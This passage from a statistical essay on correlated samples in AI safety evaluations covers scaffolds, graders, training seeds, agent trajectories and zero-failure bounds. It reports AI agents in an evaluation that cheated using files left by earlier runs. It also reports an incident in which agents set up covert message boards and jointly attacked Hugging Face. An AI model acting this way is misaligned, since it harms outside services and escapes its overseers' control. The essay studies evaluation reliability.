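Their results also show how strongly repeated runs on the same task agree. Devstral 2, a coding model from Mistral, succeeded in 63.5% of runs in the simpler scaffold. It solved 76% of tasks at least once in five attempts and 49% all five times. If every run had independently had a 63.5% chance of success, those figures would have been 99% and 10%.

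At temperature 0, every repeat should in principle be identical, so repeats would add no evidence about the model. In practice they often differ slightly, because rounding depends on how the computer groups and divides the calculations. A rounding difference can change one token, and later tokens build on it. Bjarnason and colleagues found that trajectories often diverged within the first few percent of their length, and that the spread between passes was no smaller at temperature 0 than at the recommended settings.

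Despite these accidental differences, the repeats are not independent evidence, since they still share the task and everything else about the test. The repeats may also measure the wrong quantity. DeepSWE-Preview, another of the coding models, solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0 in the same scaffold. Someone who plans to run it at temperature 1 would learn little about its success rate at that setting from any number of runs at temperature 0.

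Repeats can also agree for a reason unrelated to the model. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, asked AI graders to score the same answers three times, but the service relaying the requests saved earlier replies and sent them again. At first, 99.8% of the sets of repeats contained identical copies, which made the graders look perfectly consistent. Anand noticed only because each reply carried an identification number.

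*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) measured ρ directly by running agents up to 64 times on each question. ρ ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a test of reasoning and tool use, and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which requires agents to combine facts from several documents. Both tests measure task success.

On the 26 hardest GAIA questions, each run 64 times, GPT-5 with web search had a success rate of 44.2% and a ρ of 0.629. With ρ this high, most of the repeats add almost nothing. The 1,664 runs are equivalent to about 41 independent ones, and even unlimited runs of the same questions would not improve on that. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend a formula for the standard error that divides by the total number of runs, which gives 1.2 points here. Using the effective sample size gives 7.8 points, so their formula is unsuitable for generalising to other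 questions.

Mustahsan and colleagues interpret a high ρ as a sign of a reliable agent, because the agent then tends to get the same result each time it attempts a question. This interpretation is reasonable, and it is compatible with repeated runs adding less information. If an agent is perfectly consistent, the tester needs only one run per question and can use the remaining runs on new questions.

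### Scaffolds

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) crossed scaffolds with models and test items. Six models answered items from four benchmarks on social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with a user to please them) and whether the model refuses the right requests. Each model answered directly and in three scaffolds. ReAct lets a model alternate between reasoning and using tools. A second scaffold adds another copy of the model as a critic. The third, map-reduce, splits a question into parts, has separate calls to the model answer them, and combines the answers. After exclusions, including all of Gemini 3 Pro's sycophancy results, 60,112 responses remained.

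| Configuration | Safe responses | Change from direct use | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 75.9% | | |
| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 points | −1.2 to −0.2 |
| Critic | 75.0% | −0.8 points | −1.5 to −0.2 |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 points | −8.1 to −6.4 |

As in Żatuchin's comparison of four models, using the same items throughout makes the estimated differences more precise. If Gringras had treated the responses as independent, the interval for ReAct would have been −1.7 to +0.2, which includes zero.

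An average over models can hide large changes in opposite directions, so the small pooled effects of ReAct and the critic don't show that a company can ignore scaffolds. On the sycophancy items, map-reduce raised the pooled share of safe answers by only 0.4 points, but it lowered the share for Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised it for Llama 4 by 18.8. This 35.6-point difference is an interaction between model and scaffold, and a company that uses either model needs that model's own result.

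Part of the map-reduce effect may come from how the test presents its questions. Most items are multiple-choice, but the calls that answer the separate parts usually don't see the options. In a smaller experiment with five models, Gringras found that 33.7% of answers to sycophancy items were safe in multiple-choice form and 53.3% in open-ended form. The two forms also had different scoring methods, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the gap comes from a change in the models' behaviour.

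Gringras also reports that the choice of scaffold explains 0.5% of the variance in outcomes, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. The 0.5% is a share of the variance between single responses, so it is a poor guide to the error in an average. The variance left after accounting for models, scaffolds and benchmarks is 77.6% of the total, but with about 15,000 responses per scaffold it adds only about 0.3 points to the standard error. The four pooled rates in the table have a standard deviation of about three points, so a tester who ran one scaffold and wanted to generalise to others would face an error of about that size from the choice of scaffold.

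The size of the component also depends on what the tester varies. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) ran a scientific coding agent on four tasks in 432 configurations, crossing five settings that included its time limit, its instructions for checking its work and the size of its model. About 54% of the variance in scores was between repeated runs of the same configuration. Of the five settings, the information the agent received about how to do the task had the largest effect. Scaffolds that differ only in a paragraph of guidance may therefore give quite different results.

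### The generalizability coefficient

Gringras also asked whether a single safety score, averaged over the four benchmarks and four configurations, can rank models. The generalizability coefficient, G, is the share of the variance in such scores that comes from lasting differences between models:

G = σ²_M / [σ²_M + σ²_MS/n_S + σ²_MB/n_B + σ²_MSB/(n_S × n_B)].

Here σ²_M is the variance between models. The terms σ²_MS and σ²_MB measure how much models' relative positions change with the scaffold and the benchmark, and σ²_MSB covers the remaining variation. A G of 1 means the models would rank the same on any other set of scaffolds and benchmarks of the same kind, while a G of 0 means the ranking is due entirely to which set was chosen. G is also roughly the expected correlation between the models' scores on two separate sets.

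Gringras estimated G at 0.251. This corresponds to standard deviations of 2.6 points for lasting differences between models and 4.5 points for error from the choice of tests. Most of the error comes from the benchmarks, because a model that does well on bias may do poorly on sycophancy. Tripling the benchmarks to 12 and doubling the scaffolds to eight would raise G to about 0.51.

The 95% interval for G runs from 0 to 0.879, which covers nearly every possible value. The main limitation is that only five models had results on all four benchmarks, which is too few to estimate how much models differ in general, even with more than 50,000 responses. Leaving out the sycophancy benchmark raised the estimate of G to 0.58. The results are a good reason not to base a release decision on the combined score, but they do not show that such scores are worthless.

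### Graders

A shared grader can produce an error that grading more responses won't remove. Suppose 1% of a model's responses fail, and the grader catches 90% of the failures but also flags 2% of the acceptable responses. On average, the tester will report a failure rate of about 2.9%. Grading more responses would make the estimate more precise, but it would still center on 2.9% instead of 1%.

How much graders contribute to error variance depends on the task. In Messing's study, three AI models graded 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark covering 12 kinds of hazard. About 94% of the ratings were "safe", and the graders disagreed mainly on borderline cases. Differences between graders, including those that depended on the response or on the wording of the grading instructions, made up 73% of the error variance, and differences between responses made up 21%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice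 exam scored with an answer key instead of an AI grader, Messing attributed about 80% of the variance to the questions, so adding more questions makes sense there.

For the safety ratings, using three graders and three wordings instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% and cost nine times as much. Using five wordings, three graders and eight repeats cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

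Comparing models avoids some of this error. A grader that is equally strict with every model adds the same amount to each failure rate, and that amount cancels when we subtract one rate from another. It does not cancel if the grader favours a particular model's style. Anand measured this interaction between grader and model in about 350,000 ratings, in which nine AI graders scored 42 systems (14 models, each with three sets of instructions) on a scale from 0 to 5.

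With one grader, the interaction between system and grader, σ²_SG, stays in the error however many test items there are. As the number of items grows, the generalizability coefficient approaches

σ²_system / (σ²_system + σ²_SG).

For MT-Bench, a set of questions for chat assistants, this limit was 0.60. The variance from the graders' favouritism was therefore two thirds as large as the variance from real differences between systems. With two graders, the limit would be 0.75. On AlpacaEval 2, another set of questions, a single grader needed 153 items to be as reliable as two graders with 30 items.

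The limit depends on which graders the tester might have chosen. Anand had included a deliberately weak grader and an outdated one. With only the six current models as possible graders, the limit for MT-Bench rose to 0.80, and the limits for the other three question sets were higher. When graders chose the better of two answers instead of scoring each one, the limit was 0.99, so favouritism towards particular systems almost disappeared. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so the tester has to run every comparison in both orders. Choosing between answers also doesn't produce a failure rate, so a tester who needs one must still get each response scored separately.

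Repeated ratings from the same grader do not reveal its mistakes. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* describes an attempt to estimate graders' error rates from ten ratings per item, without human labels. The usual model, which assumes the repeated ratings are independent given the true answer, underestimated the total error rate in all 42 settings.

Adding graders helps only with errors they don't share. Anand found that graders from different model families disagreed about twice as much as graders from the same family, so three versions of one model are a weaker panel than they appear. If all available graders miss the same kind of failure, averaging their ratings will not correct it, so a tester has to check a sample against human judgements or another independent standard.

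### Training runs

Training a language model also involves chance, because the training seed can determine the model's starting weights and the order in which it sees the examples. Two runs of the same training method therefore produce different models. A company about to release one finished model can ignore this variation, since all its customers will use the same weights. But a claim that a training method makes models safer or less safe applies to all the models the method might produce. The variance of the estimate then includes σ²_run/n_run, where σ²_run is the variance between training runs and n_run is the number of runs.

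In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on a narrow set of bad advice. Such training can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. An AI grader marked 27.7% of the trained model's answers as misaligned, with a 95% interval of 21.3% to 34.6%. The figure combines 2,100 answers from three training seeds, and Nadaf treats prompts as the independent units.

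An average over three seeds doesn't show how much the resulting models differ. Rates of 26%, 28% and 29% have the same average as rates of 10%, 28% and 45%. A standard 95% interval for the training method's average rate, calculated from the three rates alone, would be about 24% to 31% in the first case and 0% to 71% in the second. More answers from the same three models would hardly change either interval, so a paper about a training method should report the rate for each run.

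Adding seeds would not vary other factors, such as the starting model. Nadaf used only one, so more training runs from it would provide no direct evidence about models of other sizes or from other developers.

### Fixed and random factors

Statisticians call a factor random if its levels are a sample from a larger set that the claim covers, and fixed if the claim covers only the levels tested. A fixed factor adds no sampling error, so its own component drops out of the sum.

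Whether a claim covers only a benchmark's own tasks or all tasks of the same kind can affect its standard error more than the amount of data does. Devstral 2's success rate on the 500 tasks of SWE-Bench Verified varied between passes with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. For a claim about those 500 tasks, averaging ten passes reduces the standard error from 1.1 points to about 0.35. For a claim about software tasks of the same kind, it reduces the standard error only from about 2.2 points to 1.9.

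In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark made the best-known case for treating test items as random. Language researchers often tested many people on a few dozen words and treated only the people as a sample. Clark argued that their findings might depend on the particular words, and that to make claims about language in general, they had to treat the words as a sample too. Testing more people could not solve this problem, just as collecting more responses cannot make up for using a single scaffold.

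The economists Alberto Abadie, Susan Athey, Guido Imbens and Jeffrey Wooldridge argued in 2023 that whether to adjust for clusters should depend on the design of the study. In their view, researchers should adjust if they sampled some clusters from a larger population of clusters, or assigned a treatment to whole clusters. An unnecessary adjustment can make an interval much too wide.

The two approaches agree when a tester tests every item the claim covers or draws the items at random. They can differ when a tester hand-picks the items and makes a general claim. Under Clark's argument, the items are a sample because the claim extends beyond them. A rule based on the sampling design gives less guidance in this case because nobody drew a sample.

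Graders raise the same difficulty. Messing treats prompts and test items as random but graders as fixed, because testers choose their graders deliberately and rarely want to generalise to others. Messing's formula still includes a term for differences between graders. If a claim is only about one panel's ratings, the resulting 95% intervals are too wide and contain the true value 99% to 100% of the time. That is probably the better error for a safety claim, since readers want to know whether responses are harmful, not whether three particular models would rate them as harmful.

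### Prompts that nobody sampled

Most safety prompts are hand-written, so one might object that they are not a random sample. Nobody has a list of all possible biomedical misuses from which Zhu and colleagues could have drawn 24. They wrote four scenarios for each domain, choosing ones that were plausible and distinct. Resampling those scenarios as if they were random draws seems to assume a population that doesn't exist.

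This is a sound objection to applying the interval to all biomedical misuse, and Zhu and colleagues say that the interval does not cover every possible request. It is a poor argument for treating the 480 prompts as independent again, because that calculation also assumes random sampling, with far less justification. Treating the scenarios as fixed would be consistent, but the results would then apply only to those 24 scenarios, and few readers care about those specifically.

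A better reply is to define the population as all the scenarios the same team could write by the same rules. The interval then estimates how much the failure rate might change if the team wrote another 24. This requires the scenarios to be exchangeable, meaning that there is no prior reason to expect more failures from some than from others. That is only partly true here, because the domains differ. An analyst who treats the six domains as fixed could resample scenarios within each domain, which would probably narrow the interval somewhat.

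This kind of interval does not account for bias in how the researchers chose the prompts. Nadaf cites the original study of emergent misalignment, in which 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions the researchers had selected, but only 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. An interval calculated from the eight questions would apply to other questions selected in the same way, and it could easily exclude 6%.

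Testers can reduce the problem by treating the prompt author as another factor. If one person writes all the prompts, that person's habits affect the whole test, and adding more prompts does not reduce the variance due to the author. If authors' average failure rates have a standard deviation of four percentage points, the standard error is at least four points with one author and at least two with four authors. Prompts drawn from user logs come from a real population, but that population consists of requests to an earlier product, and the most dangerous requests may be too rare to appear in the sample.

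## Dependence within long trajectories and between agent runs

An agent generates each step from its earlier messages, the results its tools returned and the plan it wrote at the start. If it accepts a wrong tool result early on, the mistake stays in its input for the rest of the episode. The steps of a 200-step episode are therefore not independent trials, even if the tester scores each one separately.

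### How earlier steps affect later ones

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used a simple task to measure this dependence. They gave each model a list of words with a number for each. At every turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

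Some of this decline might come from the growing length of the input. To test this, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was below its starting level even with an error-free history, so length accounts for some of the decline. But the more errors they inserted, the further accuracy fell. They call this effect self-conditioning, and suggest that it arises because models learn to continue a text in keeping with what came before. Larger models were no less susceptible. "Thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, were unaffected.

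The steps of a thinking model still depend on one another because the model works from the same plan and files throughout. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) tested a counter that a model had to write down and read back at every step. Extra blocks of text in the input did far more harm to the counter, which carried information from step to step, than to the processing within each step.

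In real failures, the original fault often occurs long before anyone could notice it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model read 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and record where each fault entered. The median fault entered 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the fault and its visible symptom was 67% of the run's length.

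Wang and colleagues also describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague where to find some code. It changed its own account name to the colleague's, sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A tester who scored every turn could count more than 80 failures, nearly all caused by two early mistakes.

### The effective sample size of a sequence

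Let φ be the correlation between the outcomes of neighbouring steps. The simplest model assumes that correlation decays geometrically, so that two steps k apart have a correlation of φ^k. A step in the middle of a long episode has a correlation of φ with the step on either side, φ² with the steps two away, and so on. Adding these up gives the factor by which correlation multiplies the variance of the average:

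1 + 2(φ + φ² + φ³ + …) = (1 + φ)/(1 − φ).

Dividing the number of steps, n, by this factor gives the effective sample size:

n_eff ≈ n(1 − φ)/(1 + φ).

For 200 steps with φ = 0.9, this is 200 × 0.1/1.9, or about 10.5. The formula is approximate because steps near the start and end have fewer neighbours.

| φ | Correlation between steps ten apart | Approximate effective size of 200 steps | Exact effective size |
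|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 66.7 | 67.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 10.5 | 11.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

The approximation becomes poor only when the correlation lasts about as long as the episode.

If a step's chance of failure depends only on whether the previous step failed, φ is the chance of failure after a failed step minus the chance after a successful one. With an overall failure rate of 2% and φ = 0.9, a step fails 90.2% of the time after a failure but only 0.2% of the time after a success. About a third of 200-step episodes would then contain any failed steps, and those episodes would average about 12 failed steps each. If steps failed independently at the same 2% rate, 98% of episodes would contain at least one failed step.

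Geometric decay suits disturbances that fade, such as a confusing error message that the agent eventually gets past. It is the wrong model when an early decision affects all later steps equally. If the agent opens the wrong customer's account at step 3, that choice affects step 200 as much as step 4. The correlation is then the same however far apart two steps are, and the effective sample size of one episode cannot exceed 1/ρ, as with any other cluster.

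Many episodes probably combine the two patterns. Suppose the plan contributes a constant correlation of 0.05, and the remaining correlation shrinks by a factor of φ = 0.9 with each step. Then 200 steps are equivalent to about 7 independent ones, 2,000 steps are equivalent to about 17, and no episode, however long, is equivalent to more than 20. Without the constant part, 2,000 steps would be equivalent to about 105.

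A tester cannot detect the constant part from one trajectory. Suppose half of an agent's episodes start from a bad plan and fail at 30% of their steps, scattered at random, while the other half have no failed steps. Within any one episode, neighbouring steps look unrelated, so the estimate of φ is about zero and the tester treats the 200 steps as independent. Across episodes, ρ is 0.18, and the 200 steps are equivalent to only 5.5 independent ones.

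The remedy is to run more episodes and cluster the standard error by episode. This calculation uses only the episode totals, so it works for any pattern of correlation within an episode. Estimating φ is useful mainly when there are only a few very long episodes.

### First failures and later ones

Suppose a model in the running-total task makes one wrong addition at turn 20 and adds correctly from then on. Its total is wrong at every turn from 20 to 100. Sinha and colleagues measure step accuracy by scoring each addition on its own, even if the starting total was wrong, so they would count one error in 100 steps. A tester who compares each total with the correct one would count 81 errors. Under Sinha and colleagues' measure of task accuracy, which requires every step to be right, the run counts as one failed task.

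The correct count depends on the question.

| Question | What to count |
|---|---|
| How likely is a task to finish without any failure? | Episodes with at least one failure |
| How long can the agent run before someone should check it? | Steps before the first failure |
| How often does something new go wrong? | Failures that earlier ones did not cause |
| How much will the damage cost? | All failures, including the consequences of earlier ones |
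| How often does the agent recover? | Outcomes after the first failure |

The first two questions involve the hazard from the section on conversion, which excludes steps after the first failure. The third is the hardest because it requires judging causes. *FALAT* (2026), a method for tracing agent failures, looks for the smallest set of steps that, if corrected, would have produced the expected outcome. Wang and colleagues instead record the earliest fault whose consequences reach the final failure, and add a second fault only if the first did not cause it.

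Different definitions can locate the error at different steps. Human annotators had already marked a decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, and Wang and colleagues placed the origin of the failure at an earlier step in 37 of these. A count of separate faults is therefore likely to be less reproducible than a count of failed episodes.

Wang and colleagues also report that 72% of the runs contained evidence against the error before the final failure, and that in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. These figures do not show that agents rarely recover, because the sample includes only failed runs and so excludes any in which an agent noticed its mistake and completed the task. Estimating a recovery rate requires every episode with a first fault, however it ended.

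### Episodes branched from a saved point

Long episodes take a lot of compute, so a tester may save an agent's state partway through and run several branches from there. Each branch can have its own sampling seed, but they all share every step before the split.

For example, suppose a tester runs 20 episodes to step 100 and continues each one ten times, producing 200 endings. By step 100, 20% of the episodes contain a fault that guarantees failure, and each continuation of the others has a 5% chance of failing. The overall failure rate is 24%, and the correlation between endings from the same episode is 0.79. The 200 endings therefore give about as much information about the failure rate as 25 independent episodes.

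Faults that enter early make this problem worse, since a state saved halfway through a run will often come after the fault. Saving the state earlier may not help. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have repeated.

Branches are separate draws if the claim is about what happens from the saved point. A tester who wants to know how an agent reacts to finding a password in a file can save the run at that point and generate 50 continuations. Branching also helps find causes. *FALAT* checks whether a suspected mistake affected the outcome by using a counterfactual test that holds the earlier steps fixed and lets the later ones change. The shared history makes such comparisons more precise, but the result applies to that history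 and may not hold for others.

### Partial solutions to the same question

The loss of information can be large in data about partly finished reasoning. Noonan (2026), in *The Exceedance Design Effect*, analyses a released dataset of 25,028 partial solutions to 500 questions. Other researchers collected the dataset for work on process rewards (scores for the intermediate steps of a solution). Some partial solutions come from the same trajectory, so one can contain all of another. Noonan groups the partial solutions by question, which also accounts for this overlap.

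Noonan asks how precisely the data can locate a cutoff that about 89% of partial solutions score below. The outcome for each partial solution is whether its score is below the cutoff. In the version of 1 October 2026, the correlation between outcomes for the same question is 0.495, and the cluster size averaged over partial solutions is 61.3. The design effect is 1 + 60.3 × 0.495, or 30.8, so the effective sample size is about 812.

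Noonan also measured the loss directly by drawing 500 whole questions at random with replacement, setting a new cutoff, and repeating this 4,000 times. The share of partial solutions below the cutoff had a standard deviation 4.46 times as large as when Noonan drew partial solutions individually, which implies an effective size of about 1,300. The formula gave 812, but it assumes that the number of partial solutions per question is unrelated to their scores. Questions with more partial solutions tended to have lower scores, which Noonan considers one possible reason the two estimates differ. By either estimate, the data contain only 3% to 5% as much information about this cutoff as their nominal size suggests.

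The result depends on how the analyst handles ties. The scores take only nine values, and two thirds of the scores are zero, so Noonan broke ties by adding small random amounts. Without this step, drawing whole questions increased the standard deviation by only 9%. The score is also a proxy for the one used in the original research, which is not public. These figures therefore do not measure how often a deployed system fails, and a different cutoff would give a different effective sample size.

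### An adaptive campaign as one trial

Attackers make dependence stronger by learning as they go. In an adaptive campaign, a tester sends a probe (a test message) and uses the reply to choose the next one. Kaur counts a campaign of a hundred probes as one trial because the probes are neither independent nor alike. An independent repetition has to start from the beginning, with a different operator or seed and no shared state. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the paper's calculations in their own favour by counting the probes separately.

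The argument is correct for claims about how often such a campaign would succeed, since one campaign provides one outcome. But it would be wrong to discard the rest of the record.

A single harmful reply shows that the model can produce it, whichever probe it came from. To measure how reliably the attack works, the tester can then send the same sequence of messages in 50 fresh conversations, each of which is a separate draw. The original success should not count towards this rate, because the tester chose the sequence for having succeeded. The number of probes needed to get the first success also matters, since an attack that works on the third attempt is a more practical threat than one that takes 97.

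Even the success rate over all hundred probes has a valid interpretation. Let h_i be the chance that probe i succeeds, given everything that happened before it. The number of successes minus the sum of these chances has mean zero and variance at most 100/4, whatever strategy the attacker follows. The observed success rate therefore estimates the average of the h_i with a standard error of at most five percentage points. This average measures how vulnerable the model was to the messages this attacker sent. It doesn't predict the results of a second attacker, who would send different ones. An attacker who keeps trying one ineffective approach can get a precise rate near zero on a model that another attacker breaks quickly.

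Repeating the whole campaign helps only if the repetitions are independent. With the success rates from Kaur's earlier illustration (90% on unsafe models, 10% on safe ones), five independent campaigns that find nothing multiply the odds that the model is safe by 9^5, or about 59,000. Suppose instead that the five teams have the same training, and 5% of unsafe models have a weakness that none of them would think to test. If each campaign still has a 90% success rate on unsafe models overall, the factor falls to about 12. Rerunning one automated attacker with a new seed is enough for a claim about that attacker, but a claim about skilled attackers in general requires attackers with different methods.

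### Runs that share files, accounts or messages

Separate agent runs also become dependent if one run can leave something that another can use, such as a file, a memory entry, an account or a message. In the AISI tests described earlier, some agents reused material that previous runs had left online.

This kind of dependence can change the failure rate as well as the precision of its estimate. Suppose a tester runs 50 agents one after another on a computer that nobody resets. Each agent has a 2% chance of discovering a way to cheat. The first to discover one saves the method in a file, and every later agent uses it. No agent cheats in 36% of such tests, but averaged over all tests, 38% of runs involve cheating, which is 19 times the rate for an agent on a clean computer. A design effect cannot correct this error because it adjusts the width of the interval around the estimate, not the estimate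 itself.

The right rate depends on whether the released agents will share a memory. A company that gives each customer an isolated agent should use the 2%. For a company whose agents will share a memory, the 2% is far too low. That company has to test whole groups of agents with shared memory and count each group as one independent unit.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether agents can exploit known software flaws. OpenAI had intended to isolate the agents, but some found they could leave messages for one another through an internal system they all used. Many went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior,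 reasoning and collaboration*, they estimate that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

Dividing 700 by 1,200 gives 58%, with a 95% interval of about 56% to 61% under the usual formula for independent trials. This interval is meaningless as an estimate of how often such agents attack. One problem is that the denominator includes only agents that found the board. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents in total, 3.5% took part, and if it launched 50,000, 1.4% did.

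The agents also influenced one another. Participation among agents on the board rose rapidly from about 20% to over 90% after one agent confirmed a breakthrough. Wijk and colleagues randomly sampled 30 trajectories and found that nine had received assignments traceable to a single coordinating agent. Some agents had identical tasks and formed teams.

The agents' behavior also had common causes that did not depend on messages. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal research model, and most of the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks cannot be solved in the intended way, which led agents to look for ways to cheat. Many agents wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 showed interest in learning about the scorer.

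The number of independent observations in the incident depends on the question. For estimating the chance that a launch of this kind leads to a coordinated attack, the incident is one observation. We cannot calculate an effective sample size for the 1,200 agents, because they all used the same board and so form a single cluster, and estimating ρ requires more than one. Even a ρ of 0.1 would limit their effective sample size to about 10.

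There is much more evidence about how an agent reacts once it finds such a board. During the attack, 533 agents were active on the board, and over 90% quickly joined in. They faced much the same situation but generated their own responses, like branches from a saved point. Their behaviour is strong evidence that this model tends to join an attack already in progress, but weak evidence about other models or about a board whose first messages had urged restraint.

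Agents also set up message boards more than once. The agent that started the main board did not know that others had started a different one about five hours earlier. Scientific American reports that agents re-created a board by another method after OpenAI deleted the first and rebuilt the system. These events are too closely related to give a reliable rate, but they make it unlikely that the communication was a single fluke.

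To estimate what agents do on their own, an analyst could cut each transcript at its first contact with the board and treat the run as censored from then on. The analyst would also need transcripts from agents that never found the board. OpenAI supplied the roughly 1,300 transcripts in the investigation and found most of them by searching for contact with the board, so they cannot support this estimate. The figure of 700 also has the problem of a shared grader, because Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to classify the transcripts and warn that it made errors.

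### What makes runs independent

For runs to be independent, the tester has to reset the agent's memory, files and accounts before each one, along with anything the agent changed on outside services. Restarting the agent's own computer is not enough if the agent left a message on a website or in a shared software repository during an earlier run.

The runs also must not share a channel, meaning that no run can write anything another can read. This requirement covers systems that nobody designed for communication, as the Hugging Face incident shows. A tester can check for shared channels by leaving a harmless marker in one run and searching for it from another, but this only finds channels the tester thinks to try.

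Finally, the tester has to draw each task separately from the target population, because a hundred isolated agents given the same impossible task will still tend to fail together. Shared services can also make runs fail in the same way without any contact between them. In one collection that Wang and colleagues examined, 26 of 58 failed runs ended after a model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

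Even with these precautions, runs of one model in one scaffold provide independent evidence only about that combination. If a tester later discovers that some runs could communicate, it is safest to treat all runs that had access to the shared channel as one cluster, even if this leaves only one cluster in the whole test.

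## What zero or few failures show when samples are correlated

Correlation makes a failure rate harder to measure and changes how often a test finds no failures. Suppose a tester draws one prompt at random from a population with an average failure rate of 1% and samples 100 responses to it. If every prompt has a failure rate of exactly 1%, the chance of no failures is 0.99^100, or 37%. If half the prompts have a rate of 2% and the other half never fail, the average rate is still 1%, but the chance of no failures rises to 57%, which is the average of 13% for the first half and 100% for the second.

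Whenever prompts have different failure rates, a run of passing responses to one prompt is more likely than the average failure rate implies. A prompt with failure rate θ produces m passing responses in a row with probability (1 − θ)^m. For m of 2 or more, this curve bends upwards, so its average over the prompts is higher than its value at the average rate. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) prove the same result with success and failure swapped. When models attempt a maths problem many times, correlated attempts are less likely to include a correct answer at a fixed average success rate.

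### The beta-binomial chance of no failures

The distribution of failure rates across prompts determines how much more likely a clean result becomes. In the beta-binomial model, the density of prompts with failure rate θ is proportional to θ^(α−1) × (1 − θ)^(β−1). The average rate is p = α/(α + β), and the intraclass correlation is ρ = 1/(α + β + 1).

Each passing response is evidence that the prompt has a low failure rate. It multiplies the density by 1 − θ, which has the same effect as adding 1 to β. After j passes, the chance that the next response fails is therefore α/(α + β + j). Written in terms of p and ρ, this is

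p(1 − ρ) / [1 + (j − 1)ρ].

With p at 1% and ρ at 0.1, the first response fails with probability 1%. After nine passes the chance is down to 0.5%, and after 99 it is 0.08%. Multiplying the chances of passing at each step gives

P(no failures in m responses) = product over j = 0, …, m − 1 of {1 − p(1 − ρ)/[1 + (j − 1)ρ]}.

When p is small, we can add up the failure chances, which total 22.9p for 100 responses with ρ = 0.1. A hundred responses to one prompt are then as likely to contain no failures as about 23 independent responses.

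The formula assumes that responses to a prompt are independent once we know the prompt's failure rate. Bay and Yearick checked this on a released log in which a small model attempted each of 500 maths problems 256 times, in five sessions. Two attempts at the same problem had a correlation of 0.40, nearly all of it from differences in difficulty between problems. Differences between sessions contributed about 0.0007. The assumption therefore seems safe for repeated answers to a fixed prompt, but not for agents that share files or messages.

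### Clean results from unsafe models

Kaur defines "false certification" as a clean result from a model whose true failure rate is too high. The next table gives Kaur's probabilities of this for independent prompts. The middle column is for a test suite the size of the largest of the eight public ones Kaur reviewed.

| True failure rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
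| 1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% |

A run of 520 prompts with no failures is good evidence against a failure rate of 1%, but almost no evidence against a rate of 0.01%. Kaur adds that clustering makes such a run more likely at either rate.

To calculate the size of this effect with the beta-binomial formula, suppose the 520 prompts come from 20 templates with 26 prompts each, and the true failure rate is 0.1%.

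| Correlation within templates | Chance of a clean result |
|---|---|
| 0 | 59.4% |
| 0.1 | 77.7% |
| 0.5 | 92.6% |
| 1 | 98.0% |

With ρ = 0.1, bringing this chance below 5% would take 238 such templates, or 6,188 prompts, compared with 2,995 independent prompts.

### The opening case

When a test draws 100 prompts independently and collects 10,000 responses, the chance of no failures is the chance that one prompt's responses are all clean, raised to the power of 100. If there are no failures, the 95% upper bound for prompts in general is the value of p that makes this chance 5%.

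| Assumption | 95% upper bound per response | Chance of a clean test if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| All responses independent | 0.03% | 0.005% |
| Beta-binomial model, ρ = 0.1 | 0.13% | 10% |
| Effective sample size in the rule of three, ρ = 0.1 | 0.33% | 40% |
| Only prompts independent | 2.95% | 90% |

The first bound, 3/10,000, assumes that every prompt has the same failure rate, so another response to an old prompt is as informative as a response to a new prompt.

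The second bound counts each of the 100 prompts as 22.9 independent responses, for a total of 2,290, which gives 3/2,290, or 0.13%. It requires a value for ρ and assumes that failure rates follow a beta distribution.

The third calculation uses the design effect, which is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9. The effective sample size is 10,000/10.9, or 917, so the upper bound is 3/917, or 0.33%. This assumes that an effective sample size chosen to match the variance also gives the right probability of seeing zero failures.

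The last bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/100). It is exact if each prompt either always fails or never does. It is still valid for any other pattern, because (1 − θ)^100 is never more than 1 − θ, so the probability that a randomly drawn prompt shows no failures is at most 1 − p. A tester who knows nothing about ρ can therefore justify an upper bound of 2.95%, but nothing lower, provided that the prompts are independent draws.

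### Why the two middle bounds differ

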